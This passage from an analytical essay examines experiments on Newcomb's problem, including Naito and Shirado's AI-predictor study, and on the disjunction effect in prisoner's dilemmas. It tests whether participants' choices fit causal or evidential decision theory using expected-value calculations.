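| 0.62 | $1.86 | $2.14 | two boxes | two boxes |
| 2/3 | $2.00 | $2.00 | indifferent | two boxes |
| 0.73 | $2.19 | $1.81 | one box | two boxes |

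Someone who holds the average belief and wants the money should therefore take both boxes under either theory, yet about 131 of the 301 people in the two AI groups took only one. At the standard stakes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, an accuracy of 0.62 would be far above EDT's threshold, and the same choices would look like ordinary evidential reasoning. Naito and Shirado chose the low ratio to keep payments within the usual range for online studies without making the guaranteed dollar negligible. The low ratio also means that one-boxing can count against both theories.

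### Could the one-boxers still be evidential reasoners?

The calculation uses an average, and some individuals may have put the AI's accuracy well above it. Perhaps the one-boxers put it above two thirds and everyone else put it lower. With 45% of the non-chat group one-boxing and an overall average of 62.1, the one-boxers' average would then have to be at least 8 points higher than the two-boxers'. In the chat group, the gap would have to be at least 6 points.

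Naito and Shirado found no statistically significant difference between one-boxers' and two-boxers' estimates in either group. The p-value was 0.634 in the chat group, which makes a gap of the required size look unlikely there, and 0.080 in the other group, where such a gap is more plausible. The tests could have missed a real difference, especially since people answered with a slider and many of them were probably guessing. Some of the one-boxers may well have been evidential reasoners with high estimates. To count them, we would need each person's estimate alongside their choice. Naito and Shirado say their data will be available upon publication.

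A more serious problem is that the question asked people about accuracy only for the choice they had made, while EDT requires an estimate for both choices. At these stakes, an evidential reasoner one-boxes if r₁ + r₂ > 4/3, where r₁ is the accuracy if they one-box and r₂ is the accuracy if they two-box. One-boxers estimated only r₁, and two-boxers only r₂.

Suppose a one-boxer answers 62 but thinks the AI would be right about 80% of people who take both boxes. One-boxing is then worth $1.86 and two-boxing 0.2 × $3 + $1 = $1.60, so their choice fits EDT. Another one-boxer might answer 80 only because they think the AI nearly always guesses "one box". If they think it would be right about only 30% of two-boxers (r₂ = 0.3), two-boxing is worth $3.10 and one-boxing $2.40, so their choice doesn't fit EDT despite their higher answer. A second slider about the choice they had not made would have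 distinguished these two cases.

People also gave their estimates after choosing, so they may have adjusted them to justify their choices. Naito and Shirado think this unlikely because participants had not yet seen the outcome, but people can want to justify a choice before they know how it turned out. Someone who has just given up a dollar has a reason to think the AI accurate, since an accurate AI would have put $3 in Box B, and someone who took both boxes has a reason to hope it was wrong. Both motives would push one-boxers' estimates above two-boxers'. If they did, the two groups' beliefs were even closer before they chose than the reported estimates, which makes it harder to explain the choices by differences in belief.

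The averages make it hard to believe that all or nearly all of the one-boxers were following EDT, unless many of them thought the AI was much better at recognizing two-boxers. But the averages don't prove that any particular person violated both theories.

### Giving up a dollar to a random device

The random groups are a clearer case. A wheel or random generator made the predictions, which were right half the time whatever participants chose, so one-boxing was worth $1.50 on average and two-boxing $2.50. A taste for risk would not favor one-boxing either, because taking both boxes paid exactly $1 more whether Box B was full or empty. Even so, 26 of 100 people one-boxed in Study 1 and 46 of 300 in Study 2.

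These people had passed a comprehension check, but they may not have applied what they had read. Some probably clicked carelessly or misremembered the rules. Some may have felt that taking both boxes was greedy, and so cared about something other than money. The wheel may also have seemed like a predictor, because its result "indicated" one of the participant's two options and Box B was full if that option was one-boxing. Someone who half-believed that the wheel would match their choice could one-box for the same reason as people in the AI groups, but the average estimates of about 50 suggest that few people believed this when asked directly.

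If the same share of people in the AI groups one-boxed for reasons unrelated to prediction, those reasons would account for about 15 of the 43 percentage points of one-boxing in Study 2 and 26 of the 41 in Study 1. The AI's supposed prediction would then explain most of the one-boxing in Study 2 but less than half in Study 1.

Confusion about AI doesn't seem to explain that remaining part. In exploratory analyses of the AI groups, people who scored higher on AI literacy were more likely to one-box, as were people with a stronger preference for risk. Attitudes toward AI and beliefs about free will or determinism were not associated with the choice. None of these measures covered whether people thought their choice could affect Box B.

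### A mixture of causal and evidential reasoning

Naito and Shirado propose that people sometimes treat the AI's prediction and their own choice as two results of the same thing, what they are going to do, and so act in line with the prediction they expect. They call this predictive binding. They do not regard the one-boxers as irrational.

Their supplementary model describes it with two quantities. Perceived predictiveness, p, is the probability that the prediction matches the action a person anticipates taking. Internal coherence, q, is the probability that the person's actual choice matches the action they anticipated. If the choice reveals nothing about what the person anticipated, one-boxing is worth less than two-boxing by the sure sum:

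ΔU(independent) = −t

If the choice always matches what the person anticipated, the difference is:

ΔU(coherent) = 2pM − M − t

The independent formula is CDT's comparison. The coherent formula is EDT's, with p in place of r, and it becomes positive when p is above two thirds. To allow for people who don't always pick the option they value more, the model passes each difference through a logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns it into a probability between 0 and 1:

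P(one-boxing) = q × σ(τ × ΔU(coherent)) + (1 − q) × σ(τ × ΔU(independent))

Here τ measures how strongly choices respond to differences in value. Each person made only one choice, so Naito and Shirado couldn't estimate q for individuals. They used each participant's reported accuracy as p and fitted one q for the AI groups and another for the random groups.

They compared this mixture with three simpler models, using a score that estimates how well each model would predict the choices of people whose data were not used to fit it. Lower scores are better.

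| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Everyone flips a coin | 830.4 |
| Causal reasoning only | 729.2 |
| Evidential reasoning only | 716.0 |
| Mixture of causal and evidential reasoning | 713.0 |

The mixture does best, but only by 3 points over evidential reasoning alone. The causal model could not have done well because −t is the same under both framings, so the model has to predict the same rate of one-boxing in the AI and random groups.

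A more demanding test would compare the mixture with a model that contains no theory of reasoning and gives the AI groups one rate of one-boxing and the random groups another. Based on the published percentages, that model would score about 673 on the same scale, 40 points better than the mixture. The mixture depends heavily on the accuracy that people reported, which explains much less of their choices than the framing does. Naito and Shirado recognize that perceived predictiveness alone cannot explain the choices, and they use internal coherence to explain the rest.

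The fit gives little independent support for that step. The estimate of q is 0.68 for the AI groups and 0.44 for the random groups, and the probability that q is higher under AI framing is 82.6%, which Naito and Shirado call indecisive. The estimate for the random groups is especially weak. Its 95% interval runs from 0.08 to 0.84, nearly as wide as it was before the model was fitted to any data. People facing a random device reported accuracies close to 0.5 on average, and when p is 0.5 both formulas equal −t, so q doesn't affect the prediction.

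The reported τ of 0.263 also needs careful interpretation. If the payoffs were in dollars, it would imply that about 43% of people one-box against a random device, but 15% did. Naito and Shirado therefore presumably fitted the model to payoffs in some other unit.

Internal coherence is also a doubtful name for what q measures. Read literally, a q of zero means that people always do the opposite of what they anticipated, which would make the choice just as informative as if they always did what they anticipated. In the equation, however, q is the weight on the evidential comparison. Believing in one's own coherence also doesn't make a person an evidential reasoner. A causal reasoner can be certain of doing exactly what they expect to do, think the AI is excellent at foreseeing it, and still take both boxes because the choice has no effect on Box B. That person differs from a one-boxer in the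 rule they use to choose, which the experiment did not measure separately from the choice.

### Three everyday stories

In Study 3, 303 people read three hypothetical stories. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer the reader a job, and makes the offer only if it predicted that they would not interview elsewhere. The reader decides whether to accept an interview with an equally attractive company. In another, a phone company has already given a discount to customers it predicted would use little data, and the reader can claim a free data coupon. In the third, a freelancing platform gives priority for a well-paid task to people it predicted would apply only for that task, and the reader can also apply for a lower-paid task that they are certain to get.

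Each participant saw one story with an AI predictor, one with human experts as predictors and one with no predictor. They made the choice corresponding to one-boxing in 26.7% of cases with an AI, 36.6% with human experts and 10.6% with no predictor. Human experts had a modestly larger effect than the AI, so the cause of the one-boxing isn't specific to machines.

These choices are harder to compare with the theories than the choices between boxes. The stories don't include the predictor's accuracy, and the benefits are things like an interview or a discount, so we can't calculate EDT's threshold. People may also decline a second interview because they dislike interviews, although the group with no predictor gives some idea of how common such reasons are.

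A more important difference from Newcomb's problem is that the phone company uses demographics and past usage to predict whether someone is a heavy user of data, not whether they will claim the coupon. This makes the coupon story closer to the smoking lesion, with heavy use in place of the gene. Claiming the coupon is bad news only because heavy users are more likely to want it. But most people know roughly how much data they use, so claiming the coupon tells them little new. By the tickle defence, an evidential reasoner should take the free data, and so should a causal one.

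### Five rounds with feedback

In Study 4, 201 people chose between one-boxing and two-boxing five times and saw the AI's prediction and their winnings after each round. The AI always predicted one-boxing for one group and two-boxing for the other. Participants were not told this.

When the AI always predicted one-boxing, the rate of one-boxing stayed about the same. When it always predicted two-boxing, the odds of one-boxing fell by about a quarter each round. The share of people two-boxing rose from 48.5% to 69.3%, and so did the apparent accuracy of the AI's fixed prediction, which Naito and Shirado describe as self-fulfilling.

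Ordinary learning from rewards would produce the same pattern. When Box B was always full, one-boxers won $3 and saw the AI predict them correctly, while two-boxers won $4, so neither group had much reason to change. When it was always empty, one-boxers won nothing and two-boxers won $1, so one-boxers had an obvious reason to switch, whatever they thought about prediction.

The final accuracy of 69.3% is above EDT's threshold of two thirds, but it would not have justified one-boxing, because a choice gives no evidence about Box B when the AI always makes the same prediction.

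In the last of Study 4's five rounds, 30.6% of people still one-boxed against an AI that always predicted two-boxing. The paper's strongest claim about the study is that the effect therefore survived five failed predictions in a row, but most people in that group did not see five failures. The AI was wrong only when someone one-boxed, so only people who one-boxed every time saw it fail every time, and they had seen just four failures when they made their last choice. The overall percentage doesn't show how many of the last round's one-boxers had one-boxed throughout and how many had two-boxed in an earlier round.

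Naito and Shirado compare the 30.6% with the 15.3% who one-boxed under random framing in Study 2. The Study 2 participants chose once, without feedback, and for the full dollar. In Study 4 the bonus was the average over five rounds, so one-boxing in one round gave up only 20 cents. A better comparison group would have played five rounds against a random device and found Box B empty each time. Without that group, we can't tell how much of the remaining one-boxing comes from the AI and how much from low stakes or the hope that Box B would finally be full.

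Repeating the game also gives causal reasoners a possible reason to one-box. If they suspect that the AI learns from earlier rounds, they may think that one-boxing now could cause it to fill Box B later. This reason doesn't apply in the last round if participants know it is the last.

According to Naito and Shirado, people who kept one-boxing against this AI still estimated its accuracy as above chance. That is a strange estimate from anyone who had only seen it fail. Some people may have used the slider to express something other than a forecast, and if so, the estimates in Study 2 should be treated with caution too.

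### Experiments with a predictor that works

Naito and Shirado's AI was guessing, as some participants thought, and Shafir and Tversky's predictor was also invented. Shafir and Tversky told participants that 92% of earlier one-boxers had found 250 points in the opaque box, compared with 17% of two-boxers, and that taking both boxes would add 20 points. For anyone who believed this, the expected value was 230 points for one-boxing and 62.5 for two-boxing, so the 65% who one-boxed made the choice EDT recommends. Neal objects that only about a dollar was at stake, so participants may have cared more about something else and may not have bothered to question the claim. The objection about stakes also applies to the sure dollar in Naito and Shirado's experiment, though that dollar was a third of the basic fee.

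Tabatabaeian, Pilkington and Dale (2015) made real predictions in *Real-world implementation of Newcomb’s thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques*. They recorded how participants moved the mouse while the task was explained and while they decided, and predicted 73% of the decisions correctly. The time a person took was also related to how consistent their movements were before and during the decision, which the researchers interpret as a sign of indecision between the two options.

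If the predictor was right 73% of the time for both one-boxers and two-boxers, it would be accurate enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing with Naito and Shirado's sums. But the published abstract gives only the overall accuracy, not the sums, the number of participants or the share who one-boxed. If 73% of participants one-boxed, a program that always guessed "one box" would have been just as accurate. We therefore can't say whether the choices fit either theory.

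The timing of the prediction also matters. Tabatabaeian and colleagues say they could predict the decision before it was made, but they don't say in the abstract whether the prediction came before participants started deliberating, or whether it determined what was in the boxes. If the computer was still forming its prediction while people thought, a causal reasoner had a reason to lean toward one box. Naito and Shirado's design raises a similar worry, because the robot or chatbot seemed to study participants after they had learned the rules.

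Neal describes how an experimenter could build a predictor that avoids these problems. It would sort people into groups by characteristics such as education and, before anyone deliberates, guess each person's choice from their group's rate of one-boxing. In one of his examples, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% one-box, and the other 20% to a group in which 55% do. Guessing the majority choice for each group correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To make the two accuracies equal, the predictor can guess "one box" for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 14% of the larger group. It then correctly predicts 77% of both one-boxers and two-boxers.

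Participants must not know both their own group and how the predictor treats that group. If they did, they could infer what is in the box before choosing, and their choice would provide no further evidence. Naito and Shirado's chatbot may have caused this problem by ending with a description of the participant's personality. Their instructions to the chatbot gave the example of someone who "values safety over greed", and a participant told this might have guessed the AI's prediction.

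The experimenter also has to find out how often each group one-boxes when people believe the predictor works, which means deceiving the first participants about a predictor that doesn't yet exist. If their choices are less predictable than they were told, the experimenter has to start again with new people and a lower stated accuracy, until the predictor can achieve the accuracy stated.

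## Do people choose differently once they know the hidden fact?

In the experiments so far, participants had to choose without knowing what was in the box. Shafir and Tversky's *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), the study that included the Newcomb problem with 250 points in the opaque box, also had participants play prisoner's dilemmas, sometimes telling them the other player's move before they chose. In many games, participants defected when they knew the other player's move, whichever move it was, but cooperated when they didn't know it. Shafir and Tversky attributed this to a failure to think through the possibilities, though an evidential reasoner might choose the same way.

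### One game under three conditions

Participants played a series of one-shot games without seeing their results along the way. They believed they faced a different student each time, so they had no reason to build a reputation or take revenge. Each game came up in three versions. In the first, participants did not know the other player's move. In the second, they learned before choosing that the other player had cooperated, and in the third, that the other player had defected. Nasu and Maruyama (2026) report the results in *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability*.

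| What the participant knew | Defected | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| The other player defected | 97% | 3% |
| The other player cooperated | 84% | 16% |
| Nothing about the other player's move | 63% | 37% |

These are averages over many games, but they limit what individuals can have done. One player's three answers to the same game form a triad. At most 19% of triads (3% + 16%) can include cooperation when the opponent's choice was known. Participants cooperated in 37% of triads when the choice was unknown, so in at least 18% of triads they must have defected in both known cases and cooperated in the unknown one.

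| Triad | Share implied by the averages | Theory that predicts it, if players want only points |
|---|---|---|
| Defected in all three versions | 44–63% | CDT, and EDT if the correlation is weak |
| Defected in both known cases, cooperated in the unknown one | 18–37% | EDT if the correlation is strong |
| Cooperated with at least one known opponent | 16–19% | Neither |

The correlation here is between the two players' choices, as the participant sees it.

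### The sure-thing principle

Shafir and Tversky thought that the pattern in the middle row violated the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage introduced in the 1950s. Savage imagined a businessman deciding whether to buy a property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win. According to the principle, he should buy without waiting for the result. Likewise, someone who would defect if they knew the other player had cooperated, and also if they knew the other player had defected, should defect without knowing which.

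Tversky and Shafir found a similar reversal with a gamble, in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (1992). Participants imagined that they had just taken a bet with equal chances of winning $200 and losing $100, and then decided whether to take it again. Most accepted if they knew they had won the first bet, and most also accepted if they knew they had lost. But most declined if they would learn the result only after deciding. Tversky and Shafir called this the disjunction effect, because people choose differently when they know only that one outcome or the other has occurred.

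They suggest that people facing uncertainty are often reluctant to work out what each possible outcome would imply. When participants realized what they would prefer after each outcome, their choices satisfied the principle. The extra comprehension questions in Greene and colleagues' second experiment may have worked the same way.

Shafir and Tversky also discuss quasi-magical thinking in the prisoner's dilemma. People who think this way act as if their choice influences the outcome, without really believing that it does. While the other player's move is unknown, cooperating can feel like a way to get them to cooperate too. Once the move is known, there is nothing left to influence, so the person defects. The heuristic that Greene and colleagues propose for one-boxers is much the same idea.

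But the sure-thing principle holds only if the probability of the uncertain event doesn't depend on the act. That is why the student who expects either to pass or to fail can't use it to justify not studying. For a causal reasoner, the condition is met whenever the act doesn't influence the event. An evidential reasoner also requires that the act provide no evidence about the event, and a player who thinks that similar people choose alike will believe that it does.

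### How strong a correlation would evidential reasoning need?

An evidential reasoner who knows the other player's move will defect, whether the other player cooperated or defected, because their own choice gives no further evidence about that move. When the move is unknown, cooperating is evidence that the other player cooperates too, so the reasoner may cooperate. EDT can therefore recommend defecting in both known cases and cooperating in the unknown one, depending on the payoffs and the strength of the correlation between the players' moves.

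*QuLBIT* (2020), a later paper on quantum-like models of decisions, lists the payoffs. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 85 and the cooperator gets 25. Two cooperators get 36 each and two defectors get 30 each. If r is the probability that the other player makes the same choice as the participant, then:

V(cooperating) = 36r + 25(1 − r) = 25 + 11r

V(defecting) = 30r + 85(1 − r) = 85 − 55r

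Cooperating is better when r is above 60/66, or about 0.91. Few people could be that confident a stranger will choose as they do.

The reward of 36 for mutual cooperation looks doubtful. Nasu and Maruyama describe it as moderate, but it is barely more than the 30 for mutual defection. It would also give two cooperators a total of 72 points, compared with 110 for a defector and a cooperator. If the reward were 75 and the other payoffs were unchanged, cooperating would be worth 25 + 50r and the threshold would fall to 60/105, or about 0.57. So whether EDT can plausibly explain the cooperation depends on this payoff.

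A threshold of 0.57 is easy to reach. If a player thinks every rate of cooperation among students is equally likely, and treats their own choice as a sample of what students do, then r is 2/3 by Laplace's rule of succession. People may also expect more agreement than this. Neal quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who found two-boxing so obvious when he first encountered Newcomb's problem that he assumed almost everyone would do it.

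However, a participant's own choice should become weaker evidence during the experiment, because participants keep hearing what other students did. After two games in all their versions, a player has heard of two cooperators and two defectors. Adding their own choice brings r down to 4/7, the lower threshold. From then on, an evidential reasoner who started with no idea what other students would do should defect. Comparing cooperation in early and late games would show whether participants reasoned like this. If they cooperated just as often at the end, they would have to believe that the next student was more like them than the earlier ones had been.

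The gamble is harder for EDT to explain. Deciding to bet again is no evidence of how the first bet turned out, so under both theories, anyone who would accept the second bet after a win and also after a loss should accept it without knowing the result. The majorities alone don't prove that the same people accepted in both known cases and declined in the unknown one. But if some did, evidential reasoning doesn't explain their choices. Quasi-magical thinking doesn't either, since declining a second bet doesn't feel like a way to have won the first. A reluctance to think through the outcomes would explain the choices in both the bets and the games.

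### Cooperating with a known cooperator

Participants cooperated in 16% of games against a known cooperator. Under both theories, someone who wants only points should defect there, regardless of any correlation. By cooperating, participants gave up 49 points when the reward for mutual cooperation was 36, and 10 points when it was 75.

Simple generosity toward the other player, though an obvious explanation, fits these choices badly. Suppose a participant values each of the other player's points w times as much as one of their own. With a reward of 75, they should cooperate with a known cooperator if w is above 0.2, and with a known defector if w is above only about 0.09, since giving up 5 points brings the other player 55. Anyone generous enough to cooperate with a cooperator would therefore also cooperate with a defector. The same is true with a reward of 36, where cooperating with a known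 cooperator requires w above 4. Yet only 3% cooperated with known defectors, so in at least 13% of triads participants cooperated with the cooperator but not the defector.

Reciprocity is a better explanation, because someone who wants to return a favour, or would feel guilty about exploiting one, has a reason to cooperate only with someone who cooperates. If we count this reason among the person's values, both causal and evidential decision theory can recommend the choice. Neal makes the related point that the usual assumptions about the prisoner's dilemma rule out most people's actual motives.

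Motives like these cannot so easily explain why someone would defect whenever they know the other player's move, whichever it is, but cooperate when they don't. If defecting is better for a player against each known move, even after allowing for guilt and fairness, it is also better on average when that player reasons causally and doesn't know the move. The exception is a motive that depends on not knowing, such as wanting to give a stranger the benefit of the doubt. Daley and Sadowski (2016) show in the supplement to *Magical Thinking* that their model of magical thinking is logically distinct from the social motives of altruism, reciprocity and dislike of inequality.

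### Does the effect appear in other games?

Croson (1999) found the disjunction effect again in *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games*. She asked participants what they believed the other player had done instead of telling them. The effect appeared in Shafir and Tversky's dilemma, in a version with unequal payoffs for the two players, and in a game with a single equilibrium that was not a dilemma. Li and Taplin published another replication and extension in 2002.

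Croson's method is also a better test of the evidential explanation. People who learn the other player's move can no longer treat their own choice as evidence about it, but people who only guess the move still can. An evidential reasoner whose beliefs stay the same should therefore choose the same way whether or not anyone asks for a guess. If asking makes people defect more, they probably hadn't thought about the other player's possible moves until then. Being asked may also have changed some people's beliefs, for instance by making them surer of their guess, which would weaken the correlation an evidential reasoner relies on.

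Quasi-magical thinking and a failure to think things through are also different explanations, although Shafir and Tversky discuss them together. In *Testing Two Explanations for the Disjunction Effect in Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Hristova and Grinberg (2010) test quasi-magical thinking against the complexity of the game. If complexity is responsible, simplifying the game should reduce the disjunction effect, because players can more easily see that defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Someone who feels that cooperating will make the other player cooperate understands the payoffs, and could keep cooperating however simple the game is.

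### Models based on quantum probability

Some psychologists think explaining the effect requires a different kind of probability. Under the ordinary law of total probability, the defection rate in the unknown case should be a weighted average of the rates in the known cases, 84% and 97%. The observed rate of 63% is well below both. In 2009, Pothos and Busemeyer were among those who modelled the effect with the mathematics of quantum physics.

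*New Empirical Evidence on Disjunction Effect and Cultural Dependence* (2017) explains the idea by comparing the gamble to an experiment in which a photon can take either of two paths. When nobody observes the path, the photon can be less likely to be detected at a given place than it would be if either path were known. Similarly, someone who doesn't know how the first bet turned out is in a superposition of two states, one for a win and one for a loss, which can interfere with each other.

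For the prisoner's dilemma, let q be the weight a player gives to the other player defecting. In a simple quantum model, the probability of cooperating can be written as:

P(cooperating) = 0.03q + 0.16(1 − q) + 2√(q(1 − q) × 0.03 × 0.16) × cos θ

The first two terms are the ordinary weighted average. The last is the interference term, and the angle θ determines whether it raises or lowers the probability. The usual objection is that nothing in the experiment measures θ, so a modeller can choose whatever value fits the data.

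No choice of θ and q fits the original results, though, because the formula never gives more than 0.03 + 0.16 = 0.19, and participants cooperated in 37% of the unknown cases. A quantum model needs a further assumption to match all three rates. *Manipulating decision making of typical agents* (2014) uses a different quantum theory. It assumes that players consider the opponent's two moves equally likely, which gives an average cooperation rate of about 10%, and then shifts 25 percentage points from defection to cooperation. The resulting 35% is close to the observed 37%, but the 37% had been known for more than twenty years when the paper appeared.

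Nasu and Maruyama show that ordinary probability can account for the effect too. The usual argument against it assumes that everyone in the unknown condition is either sure the other player will cooperate or sure they will defect. Their model adds people who are unsure. Suppose 10% of players are sure of defection and defect 97% of the time, another 10% are sure of cooperation and defect 84% of the time, and the other 80% are unsure. If the unsure players defect 56% of the time, the overall defection rate is 63%.

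Nasu and Maruyama prove that a model of this kind can reproduce any three defection rates strictly between 0 and 1, including all those the quantum model can produce. This answers the claim that the data rule out classical probability, but it means the three rates can't test the model. The model would have fitted equally well if people had defected more often in the unknown case, and it doesn't explain why unsure people defect less. Other classical models have a similar problem. According to Nasu and Maruyama, Moreira and Wichert matched the rates by adding hidden variables, but needed an increasingly complex structure to do it.

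Gelastopoulos and Le Mens question the argument from total probability. The law relates a player's choice to what the other player actually does, while the experiment varied what participants heard about it. When participants hear nothing, their choice is presumably independent of the other player's actual move, and the law holds whatever the three rates are. For example, evidential reasoners may defect whenever they know the other player's move and cooperate when they don't, even though their beliefs obey ordinary probability throughout.

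EDT is easier to refute than these models. It predicts that making the other player more similar to the participant will increase cooperation when the other player's move is unknown and leave it unchanged when the move is known. If similarity made no difference, that would count against the evidential explanation, but a model with a free angle or an adjustable group of unsure players could still fit the new cooperation rates.

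### Was the Newcomb item a real Newcomb problem?

Shafir and Tversky saw one-boxing as a failure to reason from consequences, like errors in Wason's selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Their Newcomb problem used a computer program as the predictor, and 65% of participants one-boxed. But EDT recommends one-boxing at the success rates participants were told, so the result is consistent with both quasi-magical thinking and evidential reasoning.

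Different success rates could have revealed choices that fit neither theory. With 250 points in one box and 20 in the other, EDT recommends one-boxing only if the share of one-boxers who find the 250 points is more than 8 percentage points higher than the share of two-boxers who do. If those shares had been 55% and 50%, both theories would have recommended two-boxing, so anyone who one-boxed for the points would have fitted neither.

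The philosopher Arif Ahmed doubts that anyone has ever faced Newcomb's problem. In a passage that Neal quotes, Ahmed calls even a version with a 90% accurate predictor a "science-fictional situation" that no real person will ever be in. Neal disagrees because he thinks an experimenter could build a good enough predictor. But Shafir and Tversky's item seems to fall short of Neal's conditions for a true Newcomb problem. He requires participants to have strong evidence for their beliefs about the predictor, and here they had little more than the experimenters' word. The program was also more accurate for one-boxers (92%) than for two-boxers (83%), but Neal allows some difference in accuracy.

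Doubts about the program weaken the claim that participants violated CDT more than the claim that they could have been following EDT. If an evidential reasoner gives probability p to the reported success rates applying to them, and otherwise thinks the program is guessing, one-boxing is better whenever 0.75p is above 0.08, so p only has to be about 11%. A causal reasoner who believed the set-up would take both boxes. But with these payoffs, CDT favors one-boxing if they think there is just over an 8% chance that the computer fills the box after the choice is made, based on that choice.

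## Can unusual beliefs or values make the choices fit one of the two theories?

A suspicion about the computer could explain one-boxing in Shafir and Tversky's problem, and other beliefs or values that the experimenter didn't intend could explain other puzzling choices. These explanations are less plausible the more unusual the beliefs or values would have to be, which we can often calculate from the stakes.

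### Believing that the choice affects the box

Let q be the probability, in the participant's view, that their choice determines what is in the box. If it does, one-boxing pays M and two-boxing pays t. If it doesn't, one-boxing just gives up t. For a causal reasoner:

U(one-boxing) − U(two-boxing) = q(M − t) − (1 − q)t = qM − t

So causal decision theory (CDT) recommends one-boxing when q is above t/M.

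| Problem | M | t | CDT one-boxes if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard sums | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | 0.001 |
| Shafir and Tversky | 250 points | 20 points | 0.08 |
| Naito and Shirado | $3 | $1 | 0.333 |

Dilip Ninan's suggestion that one-boxers give some small credence to influence is plausible at the standard sums, since a credence of about one in a thousand is enough to favor one-boxing. Someone can sincerely deny that choices affect the past and still give the possibility a credence of 0.002 (q = 0.002). Neal cites McKay, who wonders whether a person facing a seemingly perfect predictor might have reason to believe they can influence the earlier prediction, but sets backward causation aside because it raises too many new problems.

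Careful wording probably can't bring q down to zero either. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* mentions a referee's worry that participants might take the information the machine collects before the show to include information caused by future events. Greene and colleagues doubt that many people read it that way, but at those stakes a faint suspicion would be enough.

If the opaque box may hold $3 and the other box holds $1, a causal reasoner who takes only the opaque box has to think there is more than one chance in three that the choice determines what is in it. If they think the choice only makes a full box more likely, they have to think it raises the probability by more than 33 percentage points. Either would be a strong belief, since the contents can no longer change according to the instructions.

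People sometimes think they have influenced events that they could not have affected. Pronin, Wegner and colleagues tested in *Everyday Magical Powers* whether people infer that they caused an event because they had related thoughts before it happened. In one study, participants were more likely to think they had harmed someone with a voodoo hex if the researchers had first led them to have evil thoughts about the victim. In another, people watching someone shoot baskets were more likely to feel that they had influenced his success if they had positive thoughts beforehand.

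These studies give reason to look for illusions of influence in Newcomb experiments. But feeling some influence over a basketball shot isn't the same as giving it a probability of a third. The thoughts also came before the event in both studies, while Naito and Shirado's participants read that the box was already full or empty.

A belief in influence should also affect people's estimates of the AI's accuracy. Suppose a participant assigns probability q to their choice determining the contents, and thinks that otherwise the AI predicts by tossing a coin. They should expect its prediction to match their choice with probability q + (1 − q)/2, which is two thirds when q is one third. This is also the accuracy that evidential decision theory (EDT) requires for one-boxing at these sums, and it is above participants' average estimate of about 62%. So one-boxers with low estimates are as hard to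 explain by a belief in influence as by evidential reasoning, unless they thought a box they couldn't influence was probably empty.

An experimenter could measure the belief more directly by asking participants to imagine that a coin toss, made after the box is filled, decides which option they take. Participants would say how likely the box is to be full if the coin makes them take it alone, and how likely if the coin makes them take both. The coin breaks the link between the prediction and the person's own inclinations, so a difference between the two answers would suggest that they believe their action influences what is in the box. Someone who thinks that only free choices have this influence would give equal answers, so it would help to ask about influence outright as well, which neither Greene and colleagues nor Naito and Shirado did.

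Another option is to count something weaker than causation as influence. Leslie (1991) imagines a universe with two matching halves, where he has a perfect double in the other half. If he wants a bird killed there, he only has to throw a stone at the corresponding bird here. He calls this "quasi-causing" the other bird's death, which he says isn't true causation but guarantees the result just as well. A participant who thinks their choice quasi-causes the prediction has a reason to one-box that CDT, as usually stated, doesn't recognize. If we widen "cause" to include quasi-causes, a causal reasoner will one-box whenever the correlation is strong enough, and the experiment can no longer distinguish the two theories as it was meant to.

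### Doubting the predictor

Doubt about the predictor can explain why an evidential reasoner takes both boxes. Suppose the experimenter says the predictor is 90% accurate, and a participant gives probability p to this being true and otherwise thinks the predictor is guessing. The participant then expects an accuracy of 0.5 + 0.4p. With $3 and $1 at stake, EDT recommends taking both boxes if the expected accuracy is below two thirds, which means p is under about 42%. That much doubt is ordinary in an online experiment. With the standard sums, p would have to be under about one in 800.

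A participant can also believe the stated accuracy but doubt that it applies to them. Neal gives an example in which the predictor is right 70% of the time and sorts people into two equally common categories. Participants also know something about themselves that the predictor doesn't, such as whether they developed a headache while deliberating. They start with no idea how people of each kind tend to choose, but they know how common each kind is. If one person in five shares a participant's private characteristic, that participant should expect the predictor to be right about them only 56% of the time. The other four in five should expect about 73%, because the overall accuracy depends more on people like them.

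With $3 and $1, these two groups should choose differently even though both follow EDT and believe what they were told. At the standard sums, both should one-box. In Neal's most lopsided example, someone in a small category has fairly definite views about how the categories differ, and the box is still 5.6 percentage points more likely to be full if they one-box than if they two-box. That difference is worth an expected $56,000, far more than the $1,000 they would give up.

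Explaining two-boxing by doubt about the predictor's accuracy adds little, since CDT already explains it. Doubt is more useful for explaining why some people two-box and would also rather learn that they had two-boxed. If doubt is the reason, these people should switch to one-boxing, and to hoping to learn that they had one-boxed, after seeing a long enough run of correct predictions about people like themselves.

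Explaining the one-boxers at $3 and $1 requires the opposite assumption, that they were unusually confident in the AI. Naito and Shirado didn't state its accuracy, so a participant could have been this confident without contradicting the instructions.

### Valuing money unevenly

CDT doesn't get much help from unusual attitudes to money. If b is the probability that the box is full, and the choice has no influence on it, the advantage of two-boxing is:

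b[u(M + t) − u(M)] + (1 − b)[u(t) − u(0)]

Both brackets are positive for anyone who always prefers more money to less, whatever their attitude to risk and however quickly additional dollars lose their value. So no increasing utility function can make a causal reasoner one-box unless they believe in influence.

For an evidential reasoner facing $3 and $1, the shape of the utility function does matter. One-boxing is better when:

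r[u(3) − u(1)] > (1 − r)[u(4) − u(0)]

The threshold is therefore 1/(1 + k), where k is the value of going from $1 to $3 divided by the value of going from $0 to $4. If every dollar is worth the same, k is 1/2.

| How the person values x dollars | k | EDT one-boxes if r is above |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of x | 0.366 | 0.732 |
| x | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| x to the power 1.43 | 0.525 | 0.656 |
| Only whether x is at least 3 | 1.000 | 0.500 |

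Economists often use power functions to describe attitudes to risk. Diminishing returns, as with the square root, raise the threshold and make one-boxing harder to explain. A taste for risk lowers it slightly, but no power function brings it below about 0.656, and at a power of 2 it is back at 0.667. If participants also count the $3 fee they have already earned, the best power function lowers the threshold by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Naito and Shirado found that people who liked risk were more likely to one-box, but a power function can't explain one-boxing at an expected accuracy of 0.62.

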